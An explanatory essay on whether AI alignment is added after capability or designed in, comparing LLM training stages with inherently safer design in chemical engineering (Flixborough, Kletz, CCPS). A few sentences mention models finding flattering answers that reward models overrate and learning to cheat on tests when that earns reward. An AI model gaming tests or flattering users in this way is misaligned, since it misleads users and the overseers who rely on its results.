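# Is AI alignment added after capability or designed in from the start?

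## The question and how language models are trained

Large language models are programs that learn to produce text by training on very large collections of writing. They run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and companies also use them to write software and carry out research tasks. Developers first train most of these models to predict text, a long stage that gives them broad knowledge and skill. Later stages turn the model into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. A model's capability is what it can do, and its alignment is roughly whether it tries to do what its developers and users intend.

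Suppose a model has finished the long first stage of training and can write working code, explain virology, and produce a scam email as fluently as a doctor's letter. The developer now trains it to behave well. This may be like fitting a relief valve to a finished chemical plant, where the valve opens if the pressure climbs too high but the reaction that builds the pressure continues. Or it may be more like choosing the chemistry so that dangerous pressure never arises. Chemical engineers call this second approach inherently safer design, because it removes or shrinks a hazard instead of adding equipment to control it. Which comparison fits depends on what each stage of training does to a model.

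### Pretraining and midtraining

Few companies publish how they train their models, but the Allen Institute for AI has documented every stage of developing its Olmo 3 model family and released the data and code (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025). The models come in two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts).

Pretraining starts from raw text. For Olmo 3 this was up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and similar material, a token being a word or a piece of one. The model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then nudges the parameters so that the token that did come next gets a higher probability. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate": the model sees the first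 three words, and what counts is the probability it gave to the fourth. The quantity that training pushes down, the loss, is the average over all N tokens of the negative logarithm of that probability:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | all the tokens before it)

A model that gives "chocolate" a probability of 0.25 has a loss of 1.39 on that token. At a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69.

Nothing in the formula rewards honesty or penalises harm. If the corpus contains both phishing emails and letters of apology, a model lowers its loss by predicting either one well. Developers influence the result through the documents they choose, but they have mostly chosen with quality and skill in mind. A pretrained model continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with five more questions, as in an exam paper.

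Midtraining follows pretraining and uses the same objective with better data. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and proposes that it mean any phase between pretraining and post-training that uses more specialised data than pretraining, usually mixed with some of the general corpus. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists mathematics, coding, reasoning and handling long documents as the abilities developers try to strengthen in this phase.

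Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, which combined the best of the pretraining data with mathematics and code problems, question answering and instruction following. A further 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on the model's size, taught it to work with long documents. Ettinger and colleagues also included sample instructions and worked-out reasoning to prepare the model for the next stage, so it picked up some of the assistant's manner before anyone began training it as an assistant.

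The result is called the base model until it goes through post-training, and it is already capable. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model scored 81% on a standard set of grade-school math problems and 44% on MATH, a harder set drawn from competitions.

### Post-training and learning from human feedback

Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. Ettinger and colleagues apply three methods in turn. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example conversations. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers in which one is better than the other. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, receives a score for each, and shifts towards those that score well. Where the task allows, the score comes from an objective check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

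The best-known form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and it has three steps.

1. **Collect comparisons.** The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a person marks the better one. Anthropic, in its system card for Claude Opus 5 (2026), mentions hiring crowd workers for this kind of preference selection, among other jobs.
2. **Fit a reward model.** A second model learns to give each answer a number, r, such that preferred answers get higher numbers. The usual assumption is that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores mean a coin toss, and a lead of 2 points means that people should prefer A about 88% of the time. Training picks the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.
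3. **Optimise against it.** The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning raises the probability of high-scoring ones. Developers normally subtract a penalty that grows as the model drifts from where it started: the quantity to maximise is the average of r − β × ln(p_new / p_old), where p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the new and the old model give to the answer, and β sets how strict the penalty is.

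The penalty is needed because the reward model only estimates what people want. A language model trained heavily to score well will find answers that the reward model overrates, such as long and flattering ones. Olmo 3 uses a shortcut called direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model.

RLHF shapes a model's manner and conduct, but post-training as a whole can also greatly improve its performance on tasks such as math. Olmo 3.1 Think, which writes out its reasoning before answering, scored 96% on MATH after post-training, while its base model scored 44%. The two scores come from different test suites, so the gap is only a rough guide, but it is far too large for changes in manner and conduct alone to explain it.

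### How large each stage is

Pretraining uses far more data than the later stages of training. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) collects the figures for Olmo 3 and another open model, SmolLM3. Until recently, pretraining also took far more computing time. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that post-training took 5,000 of the 2.79 million graphics processor (GPU) hours used to train the model. *EngGPT2* (2026), which describes a smaller open model, reports a larger but still minor share for post-training.

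| Model | Unit | Pretraining | Midtraining or context extension | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 (7B) | tokens | 5.93 trillion (97%) | 150 billion (2%) | 45 billion (0.7%) |
| SmolLM3 | tokens | 8 trillion (71%) | 3.2 trillion (28%) | 37.5 billion (0.3%) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GPU-hours | 2,664,000 (96%) | 119,000 (4%) | 5,000 (0.2%) |
| EngGPT2 | GPU-hours | 235,000 (94%) | 12,000 (5%) | 4,000 (2%) |

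These shares are now a poor guide to the strongest models, because developers have greatly increased the computing power they use for reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) credits larger post-training runs and a better reinforcement learning method for performance comparable to GPT-5's. After releasing Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues continued their best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs. The extension took about 4,700 GPU-days, more than a tenth of the roughly 40,700 used for the main pretraining run. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports a cost of $2.6 million for the reinforcement learning of its larger model alone. By comparison, the whole original run of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, from the start of pretraining to the finished assistant, would have cost about $2.75 million at market rates.

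Outsiders can mostly only guess how much computing closed laboratories use for reinforcement learning. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) estimates that the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3 took about as much computing as the pretraining of GPT-4 two years earlier. Experiments on small models in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) are consistent with this estimate, since the optimal share of computing for reinforcement learning rises with the total computing budget.

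"Capability first, alignment afterwards" describes current practice only loosely, because much of a frontier model's skill now comes from post-training, the stage people associate with teaching it to behave well. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the reinforcement learning stage teaches models to solve science problems and write code, and also to be helpful, honest and harmless. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* describes post-training as a way to improve reasoning or to stop a model from going along with malicious requests.

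Developers could also arrange the training stages differently if they had a reason to. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) compared the usual sequence with a unified procedure that replaces the separate later stages. On puzzles, the unified procedure did better at small and large budgets, and the staged one was competitive at budgets in between. The comparison covered only puzzles, so it doesn't show how either procedure affects a model's conduct.

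### Capability and alignment

Capability is what a model can do when it tries or is prompted well. Alignment is how much a model tries to do what its developers and users intend, within the limits they set. When a model doesn't do a task, the failure is one of capability if it tried and couldn't, and one of alignment if it could have done the task but quietly did something else.

Alignment can change while capability stays roughly the same. During the training of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic kept a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. It ran automated tests of biological and chemical knowledge on this version and on ordinary snapshots, then used the best score to estimate the model's maximum ability. It included the helpful-only version because safeguards can hide an ability without destroying it. This example covers only one part of alignment, the developer's restrictions, since the helpful-only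 model still tries to please its user.

Capability can also change while alignment stays about the same. Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on a test of practical virology, compared with 0.47 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, and an average of 0.22 for human experts. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in 2026, it reported that the new model's rate of misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving users or helping them do harm, was low and similar to that of Opus 4.8. Alignment is about what a model tries to do, so a low rate of misaligned behaviour in tests is evidence of alignment rather than a direct measure of it.

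Both cases show that capability and alignment don't always go together in a finished model. They leave open whether a developer can produce one without regard to how the other was produced.

### Two answers

One answer is that a developer can add alignment to any capable system. A base model is trained on text by both honest and dishonest writers and can continue in the style of either, and post-training then makes one of these styles the default. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that the many techniques of modern AI are mostly ways of harnessing an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a huge corpus. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes reasoning similarly: the base model can already generate plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning finds and strengthens the good ones. Neither work is about good conduct, but if conduct follows the same pattern, the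 developer's job is to select and reinforce something the model already has.

This answer has practical advantages. Developers discover many faults only when people use a model, and they can repeat post-training in far less time than pretraining. For the first release of Olmo 3, pretraining the base model took about 47 days and post-training took about nine. Developers can also make some corrections after training. In *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) left five finished models unchanged and adjusted only the numerical representation of each prompt. This eliminated nearly all the responses that a moderation filter had flagged as harmful. But the method worked by minimising that same filter's score, so the result is weaker than it sounds.

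The other answer is that alignment depends on how the capability was made. The corpus that gives a model its knowledge also gives it examples of how people and machines behave. When a model is rewarded for finishing programming tasks, it also learns a way of finishing them, and if cheating on the tests earns the reward, it learns to cheat. Post-training then works on a model that already has tendencies, and it covers only a small part of the situations the model will encounter. Saglam and Kalogerias point out that a model learns alignment from a finite set of examples, while the range of possible inputs is practically unlimited. Somewhere beyond those examples, the model's behavior has to come from something else, which on this view is the rest of its training.

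The disagreement is partly a matter of degree, and experiments can provide evidence about it. If alignment is an added feature, the same post-training should produce similar behavior in base models with different training histories. If alignment depends on how a model acquired its capabilities, those models should still behave differently afterward, especially in situations that the post-training did not cover.

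The timing of a safety measure does not determine whether it removes a hazard or only guards against it. A developer who deletes papers on dangerous pathogens from the pretraining corpus acts early and tries to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model. A developer who adds thousands of stories about assistants that politely refuse to discuss pathogens also acts early but leaves that knowledge in. Late measures differ in the same way. The classifiers that Anthropic runs alongside Claude Opus 5 block dangerous exchanges without changing what the model knows. "Unlearning", further training meant to erase particular knowledge from a finished model, would remove the hazard at the end of the pipeline if it worked.

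## What inherently safer design means in chemical engineering

Engineers have long preferred to remove a danger where they could. Chemical engineers turned that preference into an explicit method only in the late 1970s, after an explosion at a factory near Flixborough, England.

### The Flixborough explosion

The factory belonged to Nypro and made caprolactam, the raw material for one kind of nylon. In 1972 Nypro completed an extension that was meant to raise output from 20,000 to 70,000 tons a year and used a different chemical process from the old plant. The new process heated cyclohexane, a liquid about as flammable as petrol, and passed air through it to produce two compounds that later steps turned into caprolactam.

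*The Flixborough disaster* (Department of Employment, 1975), the official inquiry's report, describes a chain of six reactors, each 14 inches lower than the one before so that the liquid flowed down by gravity. The reactors held cyclohexane at 155°C, about 75 degrees above its normal boiling point. It stayed liquid only because the pressure was 8.6 bar above atmospheric, so anything that leaked would turn to vapour at once.

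In late March 1974 the fifth reactor began to leak, and staff found a crack about six feet long in its steel shell. Managers decided to remove the reactor and connect the fourth to the sixth with a pipe. The openings were 28 inches wide, but the largest suitable pipe on the site was 20 inches. The openings were also at different heights, so the pipe needed two bends, and flexible steel bellows joined it to the reactors at either end. Nypro's works engineer had left earlier that year, and nobody still on the site had the training to see that this was difficult engineering. The only drawing of the pipe was in chalk on the workshop floor. Nobody calculated the sideways forces on the bellows, or noticed that a thrust of about 38 tonnes would tend to buckle the pipe. The plant restarted on 1 April with the pipe resting on scaffolding.

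It ran for two months. On the afternoon of Saturday 1 June, after another shutdown for repairs, temperature and pressure rose higher than at any time since the pipe was installed, and the assembly failed. Estimates of how much cyclohexane escaped vary; Turney, in *Flixborough 50 Years On*, puts it at 10 to 15 tonnes. The vapour reached a furnace and exploded with the force of 15 to 45 tonnes of TNT. The explosion killed 28 people, including all 18 in the control room. Many more would have died on a weekday, when the offices were full. The explosion also damaged 1,821 houses and 167 shops and factories.

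The plant had safety devices. Relief valves would have opened at 11 bar, but calculations for the inquiry showed that the bellows were likely to fail first, at 10.3 or 10.4 bar. Another system shut off the air and flushed the reactors with nitrogen if too much oxygen built up in the waste gas. It guarded against a different accident, and an operator could disable the flushing by turning a timer to zero.

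### "What you don't have, can't leak"

The Department of Employment's inquiry blamed the bypass pipe, a modification that it concluded had destroyed the integrity of a well-designed plant. It found no unacceptable risk in the original design. Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the chemical company ICI, was more critical of the process itself. According to Flavell-While's *Trevor Kletz*, he argued that the explosion was so devastating because the process was inefficient and therefore needed a large inventory, the quantity of material a plant holds at one time.

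Only about 6% of the liquid leaving the last reactor was product or by-product. The other 94% was hot, unreacted cyclohexane, which the plant distilled off and sent through the reactors again. In *Inherently Safer Plants*, Kletz says such raw material gets a series of "free rides". A reaction that converted more of it on each pass could give the same output with less liquid in circulation, so there would be less to leak.

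Kletz set out the general argument in a 1977 lecture to the Society of Chemical Industry and published it in 1978 as "What you don't have, can't leak". He asked whether plants needed such large quantities of flammable or toxic materials, whether less hazardous materials would do, and whether the high temperatures and pressures were necessary. In a passage reprinted by the engineering magazine CEP (2012), he rejected any ban on large inventories of these materials, conceded that alternatives would take time and might often be impossible, and expected good design and operation to keep the remaining large inventories under control. He complained that designers had given no conscious thought to the size of the inventory. The question had become more pressing as plants grew. Turney (2014) notes in *Flixborough* that the capacity of some hydrocarbon units had increased tenfold in the twenty years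 before 1975.

The two explanations are compatible. The bypass explains why cyclohexane escaped, while its quantity and temperature help explain why the escape was so deadly. Murphy and Ackroyd, in *Flixborough 50 Years On*, call the bypass the principal cause but add that the consequences would have been much less severe with a smaller inventory, a temperature below the boiling point or a more distant control room. Even the inquiry came close to Kletz's view in one passage, suggesting that spending on a safer original plant might often bring a better return than elaborate safety systems.

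Kletz's remedy also does not require anyone to predict the particular failure. The managers at Nypro did not foresee that the bellows would give way. A smaller inventory would have limited the damage from that failure or from a rupture of the cracked reactor.

A second disaster strengthened the case. In 1984 methyl isocyanate, a toxic chemical, leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed at least 2,000 people. The chemical was an intermediate, made in one step of a process and used up in a later one. Kletz points out that storing it was convenient but not essential. Many companies drastically reduced their stocks of it after the leak.

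### Hazard, risk and four ways to manage them

Engineers distinguish between hazard and risk. *Inherently Safer Design* (Hendershot, 2004) uses the industry's definition of a hazard as a physical or chemical characteristic that could harm people, property or the environment. Examples include the toxicity of chlorine and the energy in a cylinder of compressed air. A hazard comes from a material or the conditions of its use, so it remains until an engineer changes one or the other. Risk combines how likely harm is with how severe it would be.

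Suppose a tank holds 50 tonnes of a toxic liquid, and engineers expect a serious leak once in 1,000 years. They fit a detector and a shut-off valve that together stop nine leaks out of ten. A serious leak should now happen only once in 10,000 years, so the risk is a tenth of what it was. The hazard hasn't changed, because all 50 tonnes can still escape if the valve sticks. If the engineers instead redesign the process to need only one tonne, leaks may be as frequent as before, but none can release more than one tonne.

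Engineers commonly divide risk management into four kinds. Hendershot illustrates them with a lawn mower, whose hazard is a sharp blade spinning at high speed.

| Kind | How it works | Lawn mower | Other example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Removes the hazard, or shrinks it until the consequences are tolerable | A string trimmer, which has no blade | Water-based paint in place of paint with a flammable solvent |
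| Passive | Contains or blocks the hazard without sensors or moving parts | The deck that covers the blade | A vessel that withstands 200 psi, for a reaction that could reach 120 psi |
| Active | Detects a dangerous condition and responds to it | A switch that disengages the blade when the user lets go of the handle | A level switch that stops the pump before a tank overflows |
| Procedural | Relies on people and their training | Steel-toed shoes and safety glasses | An operator who stops the feeds and cools the reactor if it passes 75°C |

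Only the inherent approach changes the hazard. The other three are layers of protection, which leave the hazard in place but guard against the harm it could do, just as a mower's deck covers the blade without stopping it from spinning.

The table also lists the kinds in order from most to least reliable, usually but not always. Kletz explains why, using fire as an example. A water spray is active, so someone or something has to turn it on, and even then the valves may not open. Fire insulation is passive, so it doesn't need turning on, but it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can remove it and forget to put it back. If the material in the plant cannot burn, neither problem arises. But real plants have many hazards and need most or all of the four kinds.

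### The four strategies

Kletz's early principles for making a plant inherently safer were intensification, substitution, attenuation and limitation of effects. The list in common use today is minimise, substitute, moderate and simplify.

To **minimise** is to hold less of the hazardous material or energy, ideally so little that releasing all of it would do no significant damage. Hendershot describes a European company that used phosgene, a very toxic gas, to make fine chemicals. It made the phosgene in a separate process and stored many tons of it. Engineers then developed a continuous process that could start quickly and make phosgene on demand. The gas went straight to the process that consumed it, so the company no longer needed to store it.

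Better mixing can have a similar effect, because it speeds up the reaction, and a faster reaction needs a smaller vessel. In another of Hendershot's cases, a company had been reacting chlorine with other chemicals in batches in a large stirred tank. It switched to a loop reactor, which mixed them much more thoroughly, was only a third as large as the tank, and finished each batch in a quarter of the time. If each batch shrank in proportion to the vessel, the smaller reactor could still make about a third more per hour. Chlorine consumption fell by half, to the theoretical minimum. Smaller inventories need smaller equipment, so this strategy can also cut costs, and Kletz credits much of its progress to the need to save money.

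To **substitute** is to use a less hazardous material or a different reaction. Manufacturers long made acrylate esters, ingredients of paints and plastics, by the Reppe process. It used acetylene (flammable and capable of reacting violently), carbon monoxide (toxic and flammable), nickel carbonyl (toxic and a suspected carcinogen) and hydrogen chloride (toxic and corrosive). Most producers now start by oxidising propylene instead. Propylene burns easily, so Hendershot calls the newer process inherently safer but not inherently safe.

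Sometimes the safer material works less well. Kletz gives the example of purifying helium by passing it over very cold carbon, which captures the impurities. If the helium contains too much oxygen, the carbon captures that too, and the mixture can explode. Replacing the carbon with silica gel makes this explosion impossible because silica gel cannot burn, but it is less efficient.

A plant that needs a hazardous material may still be able to **moderate** it by using it in a less dangerous form or under milder conditions. Alfred Nobel did this in 1867 when he invented dynamite, in which an inert solid absorbs the nitroglycerine and makes it safer to handle. Hendershot describes a plant that switched from pure ammonia to a solution of 28% ammonia in water to neutralise acid. Pure ammonia boils at −33°C and quickly forms a cloud when it leaks, whereas ammonia in solution evaporates more slowly.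 The change cut the distance a hazardous cloud would travel downwind by a factor of up to ten, depending on the weather and the leak. If the cloud kept its shape, it would cover as little as a hundredth of the area.

To **simplify** is to remove complexity that makes human mistakes and equipment failures more likely. One company made methyl acetate, a solvent, with a reactor, an extraction column and eight other columns. It then switched to reactive distillation, in which the chemicals react and separate inside the same column. Three columns replaced the ten major pieces of equipment. The change also eliminated the old equipment's condensers, piping and flanges, and each flange had been a place where the plant could leak. Simplification can also be much cheaper. Kletz describes a plant where two people had to coordinate to operate two valves on different floors. Moving one valve next to the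 other removed the chance of a misunderstanding.

### The 2010 definition

By 2010 engineers had several definitions of inherently safer design but had not agreed on one. The US Department of Homeland Security, which was worried about terrorists releasing toxic chemicals, asked the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, to settle on a definition. CCPS held workshops with practising engineers, and Kletz endorsed the final draft. According to CCPS's *Definition for Inherently Safer Technology in Production, Transportation, Storage, and Use* (2010), inherently safer technology "permanently eliminates or reduces hazards to avoid or reduce the consequences of incidents".

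Under the definition, one technology can be inherently safer only in comparison with another and only with respect to particular hazards, because a change that reduces one hazard may increase another. For example, switching from the Reppe process to propylene oxidation removes the hazards of acetylene and nickel carbonyl but leaves a flammable raw material to manage.

CCPS also distinguishes two degrees of inherent safety. First-order design eliminates a hazard, as water-based paint eliminates the fire hazard of a solvent. Second-order design reduces the size of a hazard, or makes an accident less likely, through the design of the process equipment and without add-on safety devices. For example, a manufacturer can make TNT in continuous reactors that hold a few gallons instead of a batch reactor that holds thousands. If too much of one ingredient would make a reaction run out of control,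 a feed tank that holds only the right amount makes that mistake much harder. The helium purifier is first-order with respect to the explosion. The phosgene and ammonia cases are second-order because a toxic material remains, though in smaller quantities or a milder form.

Second-order design matters most when the property that makes a substance useful also makes it hazardous. Petrol must burn to work as a fuel, but a refinery can reduce the danger by holding less of it at a time.

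CCPS also borrowed a phrase from an unpublished presentation by Robert Johnson, who said that inherently safer designs reduce or eliminate hazards "permanently and inseparably". "Permanently" rules out protection that can lapse, such as insulation that falls off. "Inseparably" means that nobody can remove the safety and leave the rest of the process running as before. The nitrogen system at Flixborough failed this test because an operator could turn the timer to zero while the reactors kept working. The company that makes phosgene on demand passes more easily, because it would have to build and fill a new store to bring back the old hazard.

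### Why the best opportunities come early

Each decision in the design of a plant narrows the ones that follow. Engineers first choose the chemistry, which determines what materials the plant will handle and often the temperatures and pressures required. They then choose the individual operations and the site, followed by the layout and the number and size of the production lines. Next they design the equipment in detail, which helps determine how much material each vessel holds. Once the plant is running, its operators can still improve procedures and look for new options when they make changes, but most of the hazards are already in place.

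Cost is the other reason to consider safety early. According to CCPS, the greatest opportunities for inherently safer design come before companies have invested heavily in plant and equipment, and before suppliers and customers have come to depend on a technology. Murphy and Ackroyd say that substitution is the most robust of the four strategies, but that engineers must assess it during process development because changing a solvent or raw material later is often difficult.

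Flixborough shows how the options for making a plant safer narrow once it is built. The older part of the works had made the same intermediate from phenol and hydrogen, which had their own hazards but did not require tonnes of hot cyclohexane under pressure. When Nypro planned its extension in the late 1960s, it could in principle have kept that chemistry or looked for a version of the new process that converted more cyclohexane on each pass. By March 1974 it had spent about £15 million on the extension. The managers who met about the cracked reactor could still have inspected the other five or designed a better pipe, and either choice might have prevented the disaster, but changing the chemistry would have meant rebuilding much of the plant.

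Later changes can still help, as the cuts in methyl isocyanate stocks after Bhopal did, but they are often smaller. CCPS's *Inherently Safer Principles* (2026) describes a working plant where staff sampled hot, hazardous material from a reactor twice a day, and some had needed first aid as a result. Engineers found that past results hardly varied when conditions were steady. The plant cut routine sampling to once a week, with extra samples after an upset or a change of raw material or catalyst. Staff then came into contact with the material far less often, though the reactor still contained it.

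## Limits and criticisms of inherently safer design

Many criticisms of inherently safer design come from engineers who use it, and CCPS wrote several of them into its 2010 definition. By then the approach had become a political issue, because some US senators wanted to make it compulsory. Writing a law that works for thousands of plants is harder than weighing the trade-offs at one, as an engineer does.

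### Trading one hazard for another

Early refrigerators used ammonia (toxic and flammable), light hydrocarbons (flammable) or sulphur dioxide (toxic and corrosive). Hendershot recounts that manufacturers introduced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in the 1930s to eliminate these hazards. CFCs made refrigerators safer for their owners, but they also damage the ozone layer, which shields the Earth's surface from ultraviolet light. Nobody knew to look for this hazard when manufacturers made the switch. Scientists discovered it decades later, and governments began phasing CFCs out.

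Sometimes the new hazard is obvious from the start. Engineers can replace a flammable, toxic solvent with supercritical carbon dioxide, which is heated and compressed until liquid and gas are no longer distinct. It doesn't burn, but the equipment has to hold it at more than 70 times atmospheric pressure. Water-based paint avoids the fire hazard of a solvent, but microbes can grow in it because its toxicity is low, so manufacturers add a biocide.

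Engineers can often manage a trade-off like this once they know about it. Some home refrigerators now use a hydrocarbon again, isobutane, but only 120 grams of it. If all of it leaked and spread evenly through a kitchen of 30 cubic metres, the air would contain 4 grams per cubic metre, about a tenth of what isobutane needs to burn. The designers accepted a flammable material to protect the ozone layer and kept the quantity small to limit the danger of fire.

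Unknown hazards are harder to deal with. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) warns in *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a proposal to relax its own safety rules, that a new chemical or a major redesign can bring hazards that analysts do not recognise when they compare the options. This is a stronger objection to substituting a new material than to holding less of a familiar one, because engineers may not know all of the substitute's hazards.

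### Moving risk to other people

Suppose a factory uses 900 tonnes of chlorine a year, which it can receive in ten rail wagons of 90 tonnes or 50 lorries of 18 tonnes. If it switches from wagons to lorries, it can keep a much smaller stock, so the worst possible leak on the site shrinks and the neighbours are safer. But chlorine now travels past people who live along the road, and workers connect and disconnect a hose five times as often. A crash would release less from a lorry than from a wagon, so the total risk might rise or fall, but some of it has moved to people who had no part in the decision.

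For this reason, CCPS asks anyone comparing two technologies to state where the hazards are and whom they could affect. It also wants the comparison to cover a chemical's whole life, including transport and disposal.

A company can sometimes avoid the transfer. Hendershot describes a plant that received shipments of ethylene oxide and kept it in a large tank. The company built a new plant next to its supplier and piped the chemical in, so it no longer needed the shipments or the tank. Making phosgene on demand works similarly. These solutions are easiest for a company that is still choosing its site or process. A factory 200 miles from its supplier may only be able to choose between a large stock and frequent deliveries.

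Regulation can unintentionally encourage the transfer of risk from sites to transport. EPA's accident rules apply to fixed sites that hold more than a threshold quantity of a listed chemical, such as 1,000 pounds of hydrogen fluoride in one process. CCPS points out that such thresholds implicitly reward smaller inventories. A company can get below the threshold and avoid the rules by ordering smaller loads more often.

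### No clear boundary and no agreed measure

CCPS acknowledges in its definition that there is "no clear boundary" between inherent safety and the passive, active and procedural kinds of risk management described earlier. A car's air bag, for example, is an active device, triggered when sensors detect a collision. Early models sometimes seriously injured or killed small people, usually women and children, in collisions that would not otherwise have hurt them badly. Manufacturers responded with bags that inflate less violently. Hendershot suggests that this change might count as inherently safer design because it moderates a hazard, although the hazard came from a safety device. He also classes disarming the air bag as an inherent measure. Disarming it eliminates the danger from the bag but leaves the driver less protected in a serious crash.

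An engineer can handle this ambiguity by asking what would have to fail before each design hurt someone. The label matters more when a law requires companies to prefer one kind of measure, because companies then have a reason to argue about which kind they have installed.

CCPS found no consensus on how to measure inherent safety. It explained that any single score has to weight and combine different kinds of harm, such as fire, poisoning and pollution. The invented scores below, which run from 0 (best) to 10 (worst), show how much the result depends on the weights.

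| Process | Fire | Toxicity | Total, equal weights | Total, 70% weight on toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 5.0 | 3.8 |
| B | 3 | 6 | 4.5 | 5.1 |

With equal weights, B is safer. With 70% of the weight on toxicity, A is safer, and the two tie at about 56%. Chemistry cannot determine which weight is right. A fire mostly endangers people close to it, while a toxic cloud can drift into a town, so the weight partly reflects how much the designer cares about workers and how much about neighbours. The final score alone does not show that someone made this choice.

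CCPS suggests ranking the options separately for each hazard and then using formal decision analysis for the particular site. The analyst still has to weight the hazards, but must state the weights, so others can object to them. Weights would be unnecessary if one process did better on every hazard, but CCPS thinks this is unlikely.

### Guarding the hazard instead

The option with the smaller hazard may not carry the smaller risk. *IST Trade-Offs* (2010), a process safety conference paper, argues that proper safeguards can reduce the risk of a more hazardous option to that of the inherently safer one, or lower. One of its examples is air travel. An airliner carries tonnes of fuel at great height and speed, but flying kills far fewer people per mile than driving, largely because it has so many safeguards. EPA similarly says that layered safeguards at chemical plants may be at least as effective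 as some inherently safer technologies.

A calculation shows when this is true. All the figures are illustrative. Take the earlier example of a tank that holds 50 tonnes of toxic liquid, and suppose that once in ten years something goes wrong that would empty it if nothing intervened. The plant has three layers of protection: an automatic shut-off valve, an alarm that prompts an operator to act, and a scrubber that absorbs escaping vapour. Each fails one time in a hundred. If the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a million:

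0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000001 releases per year, or one in 10 million years

Now suppose that the valve, the alarm and the scrubber share a power supply, and that in 1% of cases the power is out when the trouble starts. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because one event disables several safeguards at once. In the other 99% of cases the layers work as before:

0.1 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01) ≈ 0.001 releases per year, or one in 1,000 years

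Releases are now 10,000 times as frequent, and power cuts cause almost all of them. Adding a fourth layer on the same power supply would make almost no difference, but halving the chance of a power cut would halve the risk.

The inherently safer plant in this comparison holds only one tonne and has a single layer of protection, which also fails one time in a hundred.

| Plant | Average time between releases | Size of release | Average released per year |
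|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tonnes, three independent layers | 10 million years | 50 tonnes | 5 grams |
| 50 tonnes, three layers with a common cause | 1,000 years | 50 tonnes | 50 kilograms |
| 1 tonne, one layer | 1,000 years | 1 tonne | 1 kilogram |

On average, the large tank releases 200 times less than the small one if its three layers are independent, but 50 times more if a power cut is a common cause of failure. Even if the same power cut could also disable the small plant's only safeguard, its average release would rise to just 2 kilograms a year, and no single accident there could release more than a tonne.

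The argument for guarding a hazard depends heavily on how independent the safeguards are. Engineers can make them more independent by using separate power supplies, different types of sensor and different maintenance crews. But they cannot confirm a figure like one in 10 million years by watching the plant, and the calculation omits any common cause of failure that nobody has thought of.

Accident records have the same weakness. Some refineries use hydrogen fluoride in alkylation, a step in making petrol. EPA describes the gas as lethal at 30 parts per million. It looked at 43 of these refineries and found that six accounted for 89% of the accident costs between 2014 and 2023. It tentatively concluded that most of the sites manage the risk effectively. But ten years at 43 refineries is only 430 refinery-years. If every site had a one in 1,000 chance each year of a catastrophic release, there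 would still be a 65% chance of seeing none. The record is reasonable evidence about ordinary accidents but weak evidence about rare disasters, which are the main reason to worry about hydrogen fluoride.

### Slow adoption and costly retrofits

Kletz observed that companies took up inherently safer design more slowly than other safety methods of the same period, such as structured reviews of what could go wrong in a plant. Reviewers can examine an existing design, but anyone proposing a change of chemistry has to do so early, often before any safety specialist has joined the project.

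Ashford and Zwetsloot (2000) worked with companies in the Netherlands and Greece, using audits to find where safer technology was needed and then searching for specific alternatives. In *Encouraging Inherently Safer Production in European Firms*, they concluded that a firm needs the willingness, opportunity and capability to change, and that success takes managerial as well as technical changes. A list of safer options is therefore not enough if nobody in the company has the authority or expertise to act on it.

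Converting existing plants can also be expensive. Refineries have already adopted several alternatives to hydrogen fluoride, including sulphuric acid and ionic liquids (salts that are liquid at low temperatures). But EPA cites estimates of $50 million to $900 million for modifying or replacing a single hydrogen fluoride unit. Kletz's point that smaller equipment can be cheaper helps companies that have not yet bought any. A refinery with a working unit has already paid for the larger equipment, so its owner must weigh the full price of a new unit against a reduction in risk that is hard to measure.

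This is a good reason to concentrate on new plants, but it leaves the existing ones as they are, possibly for decades.

### Regulation in the United States

US regulators have repeatedly disagreed about whether to make companies look for safer alternatives. In 1995 EPA asked for comments on whether to require inherently safer technology, but its final rule, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (1996), did not make companies analyse alternatives. It relied on measures such as hazard assessments, prevention programmes and emergency plans.

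Some local regulators went further. New Jersey's Toxic Catastrophe Prevention Act programme requires companies to analyse safer alternatives. Contra Costa County, a refining area in California, included inherently safer systems in its Industrial Safety Ordinance. The ordinance defines them as feasible changes to the process itself rather than external layers of protection, so it relies on a boundary that CCPS later called unclear.

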